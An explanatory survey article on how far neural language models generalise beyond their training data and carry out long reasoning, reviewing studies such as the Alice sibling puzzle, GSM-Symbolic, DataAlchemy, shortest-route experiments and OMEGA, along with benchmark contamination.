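# Out-of-distribution generalisation and unbounded reasoning in neural language models

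## What counts as new to a model, and what counts as unbounded reasoning

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a trained system's ability to handle cases that differ in a specific way from the examples it learned from. Machine-learning researchers have long studied it in systems that sort images or translate sentences. It is now a central question about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from much of the text on the internet and answer questions nobody wrote out for them in advance. Researchers disagree about how far these models apply general methods and how far they adapt similar examples from their training.

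A related disagreement concerns length. Many tasks, such as adding whole numbers, have no size limit, and a person who knows the method can keep going as long as there is paper. Unbounded reasoning, in this sense, means repeating learned steps for as long as a problem requires.

### How a language model learns and computes

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

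Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published all of its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a shorter stage that extends the length of text the model can handle. To become an assistant, the model then imitates worked answers and learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, so nobody has to show it how to reach them. In this last stage, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a generator writes attempts at each problem and a trainer updates the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

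Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second operation transforms the result. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the stack again.

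A model uses the same number of layers for every token, whether the token is easy or hard to predict. A 60-layer model that must answer in a single token can do only 60 layers of sequential computation before it answers, and theorists have proved limits on what a fixed number of layers can compute. A chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model writes and then reads back before it answers, loosens this restriction. Each written token goes back in through the first layer, so 1,000 tokens of working allow about 60,000 layers of sequential computation. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought.

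The question and the model's written reasoning must both fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. Olmo 3's window holds about 65,000 tokens. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, which was released in September 2026. The model's output can take up at most 128,000 of those tokens.

### Five ways a test can depart from training

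The training distribution is the range of examples from which a model learned, together with their frequencies. The frequencies matter: a model that has met a million two-digit sums and a dozen nine-digit ones has met both, but hardly on equal terms. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, put the idea formally. Let x be an input and y the output that belongs to it. Then

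p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is the rule that ties outputs to inputs. A test is out of distribution when either factor differs from its value in training. That definition covers very different situations, and Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, still describe generalisation in reasoning models as "vaguely defined". It helps to say each time what has changed.

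The mildest change is in wording. For example, a model is trained on subtraction problems about Tom eating apples, then tested on one about a librarian lending books, with an irrelevant remark about the colour of the covers. A test can also combine known parts in a way that training never did. In *OMEGA*, a set of generated mathematics problems, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a model on the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, on the roots of polynomials, then ask for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Test problems can also be longer than the training problems, as when a model trained on sums of up to ten digits is tested on sums of fifteen. Sun and colleagues give every problem a complexity score, train on problems up to a cut-off and test on those above it, so a model trained to count rectangles in an octagon must count them in a dodecagon. Changes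 of wording, combination and length all alter the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the rule relating inputs to answers, p(y | x). Statisticians call this covariate shift.

When the rule itself changes, a familiar input has a different right answer. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. If the model gets no sign that the rule has changed, it is unclear which answer counts as good generalisation. Testers therefore state the new rule in the question ("in this version of chess, bishops move like knights") or let the model learn it from feedback. Strictly speaking, stating the rule makes the input new and leaves p(y | x) unchanged. The remaining difficulty is following an instruction that conflicts with a far more common pattern in the training data.

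The last departure is a new concept, where the answer calls for an idea that training did not contain. For example, a model that had seen only positive whole numbers would need the concept of a negative number to answer "what is 3 minus 5?" (In the technical literature "concept shift" usually means a change of rule, but here "concept" has its ordinary meaning.) Sun and colleagues test a milder version, which they call transformative generalisation. Their training problems can be solved by listing cases one by one, while the test problems call for counting too many arrangements and subtracting the invalid ones. The training problems don't teach this method, but a model that has already read a large part of the web has probably seen it. Whether a test is new therefore depends on which stage of training it is compared with, and a test that is new relative to the last stage may repeat something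 from the first.

### Why novelty is hard to establish

An experimenter who trains a small model from scratch can compare a test with all of the model's training data, but nobody can do this for a leading commercial model from outside the company that built it. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European Union law. It lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources, along with synthetic data from its own earlier models, but it identifies the crawled sites only by type, such as technical repositories and government resources. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 such summaries from AI developers by August 2026. It reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider named the specific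 websites it crawls, and that most left out which version of Common Crawl they had used, so an outsider cannot look up the pages. Models with downloadable weights seldom help, since none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with its data recipe.

Many claims about novelty therefore rest on what Hupkes and colleagues call an assumed shift, in which the tester assumes, without checking, that the test differs from the training data. One of their examples is based on a classic child psychology test, in which a psychologist shows a child a drawing of an invented creature, a "wug", and asks what two of them are. A child who says "wugs" must have applied a rule, since nobody had ever used the word. Researchers can ask a language model similar questions, but without access to its training data they cannot tell whether an apparently invented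 word was absent from that data.

The worse problem is contamination, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes. A crawler may collect the file that holds a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or a blog post that explains the solutions. Developers may fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller collection) on questions much like those in the benchmark, and some include test items on purpose to raise a score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that even when access to a benchmark is restricted, its contents can reach a model indirectly, for instance when one model is trained on another's output.

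Developers filter their data mostly by searching for strings of text that also occur in the test, so reworded copies get through. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how often this happens in Olmo 3, whose open data made the search possible. They searched all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They found at least one training item that posed the same task in other words for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition programming problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

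Reworded copies of some benchmark questions can also raise scores on the rest. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on such copies of half a benchmark, at the rate they had estimated for real training data, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, while related benchmarks mostly showed no gain. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at one benchmark's type of question and at little else. The evidence that the gain is narrow is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself, because the model started close to chance on one of the comparison benchmarks. Even so, a high score on questions the model has never seen can reflect practice on similar ones. François Chollet, who created a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, partly because enough training data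 can produce skill at any particular task.

Contamination mostly inflates scores, so it casts more doubt on successes than on failures. To guard against it, testers can keep questions private, which is common practice according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), or use problems that nobody had solved when training ended. They can also train a model on data limited enough to inspect. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained one from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, so any misspelt word in the test was almost certainly new to it. However, the model was so small that its behaviour may be a poor guide to how a large one behaves.

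### Procedure, execution and room

An unbounded problem family is a task with instances of every size, all of which a single procedure solves. Long addition is a simple example. A person adding two numbers writes one above the other and works from right to left. In each column, they add the two digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, and carry a 1 if the result is ten or more. Only 200 different cases can arise in a column, because there are ten possible upper digits, ten possible lower digits, and either a carry or none. These 200 cases are enough to add any of the roughly 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, which are far more than any training set could list.

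Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, infer from families like this that more data alone cannot solve the problem, because a tester can always pose an instance whose solution is longer than any in training. Examples therefore cannot cover a whole family, but only experiments can show whether a model trained on short sums can learn the column procedure from them. Samiei and colleagues also point out that the size of a problem need not match the work it takes. A very long row of identical letters is trivial to process, while a three-line logic puzzle may need a long chain of deductions. They therefore measure complexity by the number of steps in the shortest solution rather than by the length of the question.

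A model that adds two long numbers incorrectly may have learned a procedure that works only for short ones. It may instead know the right procedure but carry it out unreliably. If it gets each column right with a probability of 99.9% and its errors are independent, it has about a 61% chance of adding 500 columns without a mistake, and about a 37% chance of adding 1,000. It may also reach its output limit before it finishes. If the working takes ten tokens a column, adding two 20,000-digit numbers takes 200,000 tokens, which is more than GPT-6 Astra can write in one response, however well it adds.

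Lack of room, unreliable execution and a missing procedure all lead to wrong final answers, but how the errors change with problem length can help to tell them apart. Lack of room causes sudden failure at a length that one can calculate beforehand. Unreliable execution causes a gradual decline in accuracy, while the individual steps remain mostly correct when checked separately. A missing procedure tends to cause a collapse just past the training lengths, with errors that recur in the same places. These signs can overlap, and a tester who records only the final answers will have trouble separating them.

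A model can also write a short program and have a computer run it, instead of working through the steps itself. The computer then executes the procedure and provides most of the memory. Whether this counts as the model's own reasoning depends on whether "the model" means the network alone or the network together with its software.

### Three answers

Some researchers argue that the architecture must change. Samiei and colleagues hold that robust reasoning will need architectures and training methods that allocate computation according to the problem's complexity. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls instead for systems that learn to predict their environment.

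Another view is that the failures come from training and from unreliable execution, and shrink as models improve. Akshit Sinha and colleagues took this position on long tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), arguing that small gains in accuracy per step compound into large gains in the length of task a model can complete.

The third answer is that a network can do unbounded reasoning once it is connected to memory and tools. Dale Schuurmans argued in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) that an existing language model can carry out any computation, without changes to its parameters, if it can read from and write to an external memory.

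## Familiar word problems with the details changed

Researchers can easily test the effect of a change in wording by taking a problem that a model ought to solve, changing details that don't affect the method, and checking whether accuracy changes. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a short family puzzle.

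### Alice's brother

Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because his sisters are Alice and her six sisters. In general, if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, each brother has M + 1 sisters, regardless of N. The puzzle assumes that all the children have the same parents. The main experiment used four versions of the puzzle.

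| Version | What the puzzle states about Alice | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

All four versions require the same reasoning and an equally trivial sum. Nezhurina and colleagues gave each version to each model at least 30 times, with several sets of instructions, some of which told the model to think carefully and check its work.

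OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4 solved version 4 nearly every time and version 3 almost never. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Every other conventional model in the main comparison stayed below 40%, and some, such as Cohere's Command R+, never gave a correct answer. When the stronger models were wrong, they usually answered M, which leaves out Alice herself. On version 3, M was the most common answer even for GPT-4o, so asking many times and taking the majority answer would not have helped.

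Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they could not handle family relations or small sums. They kept the opening sentence and changed the question, asking how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original puzzle, M + 1. Models that had scored close to zero on the original did well on all three, and most of the differences between versions disappeared. The models could therefore parse the sentence, recognise Alice as a girl and add one, but they did not reliably work out that the original question required this.

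### What a change in accuracy can show

If a model's procedure depends only on a problem's structure, its error rate should be about the same whatever the numbers, because every version takes the same steps. When accuracy differs between versions by more than chance allows, something besides the structure is affecting the answer, such as a particular number, the order of the words, or a resemblance to a common example in the training data. In the Alice puzzle, version 3 mentions the sisters first and version 4 the brothers, so word order may account for part of the gap. But word order is as irrelevant to the answer as the number of brothers, so its influence would also show that the models rely on something besides the structure.

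A gap of this kind is evidence that a model relies on familiar forms, but it does not show that the model has no general method. Claude 3 Opus sometimes explained the puzzle correctly, counting Alice's sisters and then adding Alice. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the larger models have the ability but that it is fragile.

The inference does not work in reverse, because a model can score evenly across versions without having a general method. It may have practised on that template, or the tester may have varied only details that it happens to ignore. The puzzle became public in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the following month, solved all four versions almost every time. It still did so when Bob replaced Alice. Its accuracy then fell sharply on a close relative of the puzzle that was not yet public. In that one, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice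 has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. (The answer is again seven.)

Nezhurina and colleagues suspect contamination. To show that it could have this effect, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that puzzle, but it still did poorly on the puzzle with both Alice and Bob. A month is little time for a puzzle to enter a commercial model's training data, so the explanation for Claude remains a conjecture. The fine-tuning result does show that training on one template can produce similar scores across its versions.

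### Reasoning models

The first version of *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reported a "dramatic breakdown" in all the leading models. The 2026 version reports it in "most", partly because of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. The model solved the original puzzle and the version with Alice and Bob almost every time. It also solved a much harder puzzle about cousins on both sides of Alice's family, on which GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged below 20%.

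Other reasoning models did less well. To reduce the risk of contamination, Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on newer puzzles, including one about friends instead of siblings. Alice has three male and six female friends, everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else, and nobody has any other friends. How many female friends does one of the male friends have? The table compares accuracy on this puzzle with scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

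| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 90% | 53% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69% | 90% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 73% | 94% | 0.3% |

The last model in the table, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, solved nearly three quarters of the examination problems but almost never solved the puzzle about friends. Reasoning models still did much better overall than conventional ones. Across the friends puzzle and two harder ones, even the largest conventional models averaged well below 20%, while most of the larger reasoning models scored between 30% and 60%, and o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%.

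Models with high average accuracy could still vary widely between versions of the same puzzle. In the hardest puzzle, Alice and Bob each belong to a circle of colleagues, a woman called Matilda belongs to both, and the question is how many female colleagues Matilda has. The versions differ only in how many female colleagues Alice has. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, solved the version with one such colleague more than 90% of the time and the version with six less than 10% of the time. Even o1-preview ranged from below 60% to above 80%. But the versions may not be equally hard. If Alice has only one female colleague, that colleague must be Matilda, whereas if she has six, the solver has to remember that Matilda is one of them.

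### Changed rules and irrelevant remarks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rule of a task instead of its details. In ordinary arithmetic 15 + 16 is 31, but in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, it is 32. A model that understands addition should manage both. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), they devised 11 such tasks and gave them to GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. The models were consistently less accurate under the changed rule, though usually still better than guessing. The researchers also checked with separate questions whether the models understood the new rule, and GPT-4 usually did.

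Chess gave one of the worst results. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) reports that models did no better than chance at judging whether moves were legal once the researchers had slightly altered the starting positions. These tasks test structure less cleanly than the Alice puzzle, since an unfamiliar rule can make a problem harder for anyone.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates. Each template was filled with 50 sets of new names and numbers, and 25 models were tested. Accuracy usually fell, but only slightly for the strongest models. Google's Gemma2-9b fell from 87% on the original problems to 79% on the new ones, while GPT-4o stayed at 95% and o1-mini rose slightly. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than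 changing the names.

A second experiment added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Across the whole set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and that of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, without the remark, did not generally restore its accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that the models were matching patterns from their training data and not reasoning formally.

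### Noise, ambiguity and the missing human comparison

Critics of *GSM-Symbolic* began with the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the spread of scores over their 50 sets of questions as a sign of fragility. For Gemma2-9b the standard deviation was 3.0 percentage points. Now suppose that each answer were an independent coin toss with a 79.1% chance of success. On sets of 100 questions, the standard deviation would then be

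√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) ≈ 0.041

or 4.1 points, which is more than the spread they observed. The original 100 problems are a small sample too, and their score has noise of its own. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that a proper test must allow for the noise in both sets of questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not statistically significant on those assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They replied that a pupil who can do all the primary-school problems in a test and none of the secondary-school ones may score 50%, but nobody would describe that pupil as tossing a coin on each question. Someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the names are, and Gemma2-9b sometimes failed renamed versions of problems it had solved. This is a fair standard for a perfect reasoner, but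 a model with a sound method that made occasional slips would also fail it, so failure does not show that a model depends on familiar wording.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the names-and-numbers experiment on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of those eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues had already checked the sums in Gemma2-9b's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on the original benchmark and 98.3% on the new problems. In a solution with four sums, that difference would account for only about two percentage points of the model's eight-point fall. Długosz and colleagues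 did not re-examine the problems with irrelevant remarks added, where scores fell by far too much to be noise.

Noise does not seriously undermine the main Alice result either. With 30 attempts, the standard error of a success rate is at most about nine percentage points, while GPT-4's accuracy moved from nearly zero to nearly 100%. The weakness is that a handful of related templates is too few to show how common such failures are across problems, which Nezhurina and colleagues name as a key limitation.

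A stronger objection is that the irrelevant remarks are ambiguous. People seldom mention that five kiwis were small unless it matters, so a solver might reasonably leave them out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this objection. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant remarks, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones and GPT-5.5 to check whether each remark was truly irrelevant. Only 117 of 945 passed. Accuracy on the unfiltered set fell by close to the amount Apple had reported, but on the filtered set it fell by between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from no fall.

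The retested models included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its recovery on the filtered set therefore cannot come from newer training, and suggests that ambiguity caused much of the original fall. However, a language model did the filtering, and it may have kept the remarks that are less likely to mislead language models. Ambiguity also does not explain some of the original errors. In one problem, the task is to find what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year, but o1-preview calculated the bill at last year's prices.

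Ambiguity in the Alice puzzle cannot explain why GPT-4 solved one version and failed another. Alice's brother could have half-sisters, but this applies equally to all four versions. The friends puzzle explicitly rules out the equivalent reading, and accuracy on it still varied widely between versions.

Neither team tested people. Nezhurina and colleagues state that adults, and arguably children, solve the Alice puzzle easily. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people make mistakes too, but believe people's scores on such simple problems would hardly vary. Both assumptions are plausible, but plenty of people might forget to count Alice. The important question for the argument about structure is whether people would forget her more often when she has four sisters than when she has one.

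### Models of 2026

Several of these failures have disappeared. In 2024, changing the names and numbers already made almost no difference to GPT-4o. In the 2026 rerun, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored irrelevant remarks once the ambiguous ones had been removed from the set. By September 2024, the best reasoning model no longer had trouble with the original Alice puzzle.

Both o1-preview and o3-mini still made mistakes on the puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues. But Nezhurina and colleagues tested only models from 2025 and earlier, and the base-9 results come from models of 2023, so neither set of results establishes a limit on the models of late 2026. Running the original puzzle again would not settle much, because it has been public for more than two years and a model could answer it from memory. A more informative test would use new templates, with settings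 and relations that nobody has published.

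## Small models whose whole training set is known

Even a newly written puzzle may resemble something in a commercial model's training data. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a model only on data they generated themselves. They can then also change one property of the data at a time and see how the results change. Training only on text from before a certain date gives a looser version of the same control. Models trained on generated data are less realistic, because they are usually small and learn artificial tasks instead of language.

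### Shifting letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University built an artificial training environment called DataAlchemy for *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). Each problem consists of a short string of letters and one or more operations. The operation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL, F1 and F2, a model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN. A program can check both the intermediate string, which serves as the chain of thought, and the answer.

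Models tested on the pairs of operations they were trained on were always right. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on three of the four possible pairs of two operations, F1 and F2, and tested them on the fourth. For example, a model trained on F1-F2, F2-F1 and F2-F2 had to apply F1 twice. It got every intermediate string right but only 0.01% of the answers. When the test included an operation absent from training, accuracy was zero.

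The errors followed the training examples closely. One model, trained only on F1 followed by F2, was asked to apply F1 twice to the string HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because F1 shifts each letter 13 places and doing this twice restores the original. Another model with the same training was tested on F2 followed by F1. It got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong, because it still applied F1 first and the order of these two operations does not affect the result.

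The second kind of shift was in length. Models trained on four-letter strings never answered correctly for strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model answered with four letters, TYYV, instead of TYYDV. The third kind was in format. Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question, and accuracy fell steadily as they altered more of them. This test is harder to interpret because an unknown symbol among the letters can make the right answer unclear.

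Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two much larger pretrained models on problems with two operations, with similar results.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| Pair including an unfamiliar operation | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
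| 5% noise in the question | 32% | 10% |
| 30% noise in the question | 1% | 0.2% |

They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and that its success depends on how far the test departs from that distribution. Their theoretical argument is an inequality:

test error ≤ training error + 2B · D + sampling error

where B is the largest possible error on one example and D measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The inequality allows errors to grow with D but does not predict that they will. If every test question is of a type absent from training, D is 1 and the right-hand side is larger than B, so the inequality rules nothing out.

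The experiments are also limited because their training data fit some unintended rules as well as the intended one. When F1-F1 is the missing pair, every training example that begins with F1 continues with F2, so a model that learns "after F1, always apply F2" makes no mistakes in training. Similarly, a model that has seen only four-letter strings has no evidence that answers can have five letters. Zhao and colleagues found that about 15 examples of the missing type in every 100,000 were enough for the model to learn it quickly. They regard this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution, but one would expect the same result if the model had already learned both operations and lacked only evidence that they could occur in that order.

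### Finding the shortest route

More varied training can produce a rule that works in unfamiliar places. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, generated grid-shaped street maps with some streets blocked. The main map had 2,000 junctions. They trained eight-layer transformers in two stages, starting with 10 million random walks through all the maps, including the test maps. The walks taught the models which junctions were connected, but not how to find the shortest route. Every route the models wrote at this point was possible, but none was the shortest. The models then trained on shortest routes of at most 20 steps, all on the training map. Each example gave a start, a destination and a series of moves north, south, east or west, with no chain of thought.

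The models found a shortest route more than 90% of the time on maps where they had never seen one. They knew how the places on these maps were connected but had practised planning routes only on other maps. The training and test questions did not overlap, so D in Zhao and colleagues' inequality is 1, as it is for DataAlchemy's missing pair. D therefore cannot explain why accuracy was over 90% on one test and almost zero on the other.

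To find out how the models did this, Tong and colleagues trained a small second network to estimate the remaining distance from the models' internal activity. On a map new to this second network, it picked the correct distance range out of ten up to 86% of the time. This suggests the models follow a general rule such as "move closer to the destination". The evidence is indirect, since the second network may do some of the calculation itself, and simpler linear versions did not work well.

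The models did worse on routes of more than 20 steps. Some decline is unsurprising, because a longer route has more places to go wrong. To measure how much of the decline this explains, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts, both within the training length, and asked the models for each part separately.

| Question | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One part of the route | 92.0% | 89.3% |
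| Both parts, asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| The whole route | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| The whole route, if both parts were right | 81.1% | 58.9% |

For the longest routes, accuracy on the whole route was 27 percentage points lower than accuracy on both parts, so the extra chances for error on a longer route don't fully explain the failures. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning that a model applies a rule correctly over short stretches but cannot reliably keep applying it.

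Zhao and colleagues attribute failures on longer text partly to text positions that never occurred in training. That is unlikely to be the cause here, because the random walks were much longer than the test routes. A more plausible cause is that the model loses track of its location on the route. The separate questions include the junction where the two parts meet, but in one long answer the model has to infer its location from its own moves. A model that could write down its location along the way might do better, but Tong and colleagues did not test this.

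Changing the training data made the largest difference. With the same number of examples, training on many questions with one answer each gave 94% accuracy on new maps, while training on fewer questions with up to 32 alternative answers each gave 82%. Coverage, the share of the map's junctions that appear in the training questions, set the upper limit on accuracy. Accuracy levelled off at about 90% once coverage reached 64%, if each starting point occurred with at least four destinations. With only one or two destinations, it levelled off noticeably lower. DataAlchemy's operations had at most two partners each, which may partly explain why its models failed.

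Coverage did not help the models plan longer routes, but training examples slightly longer than the test routes did. Adding routes of 32 or 34 steps, as about 1% of the training data, raised accuracy on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little even at 12% of the data, and 80-step routes made accuracy worse. The models could therefore learn to plan longer routes, but they needed examples at least as long as the test routes.

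Models trained by imitation got worse after too many passes through the same data. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded models for each shortest route, avoided this decline, but its accuracy never exceeded the best result from imitation, either on new maps or on longer routes. Tong and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning helps most when answers are easier to check than to find, and shortest routes are easy to calculate.

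Extra computation at test time also did not stop accuracy from falling with length, although sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised accuracy. The gain was smaller for the models trained by reinforcement learning, apparently because their ten routes were more alike.

### Controlled practice in mathematics

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems at a time from OMEGA's generators. They knew exactly which problems were used in this last stage of training, but not what data the model had been trained on before.

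Their exploratory tests use harder problems of a type the model has practised. One type is a logic puzzle in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out which properties belong together. The model initially solved about 30% of these puzzles. Practice on the two easiest levels added 61 percentage points at those levels and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. Gains sometimes shrank quickly as difficulty increased. For greatest common divisors, practice on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after practice on levels 1 to 4.

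In the compositional tests, the model is trained on two skills separately and then given problems that need both. Training often improved a single skill greatly. For example, accuracy on problems about rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. On the combined problems, most gains were about 6 points or less, and accuracy on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials did not improve. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model learned patterns specific to each type of problem. In some cases it had not learned the separate skills well enough, since accuracy on matching letter patterns reached only 22%. The best combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a related one reduced the gain.

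The transformative tests require a different method from the one practised. In training, the model finds the roots of polynomials such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240, where it can list the possible fractions and try each one. The test includes

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

which has no such root. The substitution x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, a quadratic equation in t⁵. Practice improved the familiar problems but left accuracy on the transformative ones near zero in most settings. One setting gained 10 points, but there the model was still using the old method on variants easy enough for it to work. On problems about the rank of a matrix, practice did harm: accuracy on the transformative version fell by 30 points from 70%.

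Sun and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, without further training. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the easiest problems and close to zero on the hardest. Arithmetic mistakes did not fully explain the drop. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix rank, calculation made up about 65% of the reasoning at the easiest level and less than 40% at the hardest, while guesses about the answer took up a larger share. The calculations in these answers were more accurate at the harder levels.

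### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

OMEGA's results bear on a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities or only brings out those a model acquired in pretraining. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) cannot solve even in many attempts. When Yang Yue and colleagues made this comparison in 2025, base models caught up at large k, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

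*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its success rate on a single attempt was 24%. Training mainly made correct solutions more frequent, although longer training also modestly improved the model's reasoning.

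Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find where in a solution this training matters, Zhang and colleagues had the base model write the solutions again, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This changed 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%.

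The base model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution, but it could not reliably make the right choices at the critical points. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's preferred token at those points, accuracy was only 14.7%.

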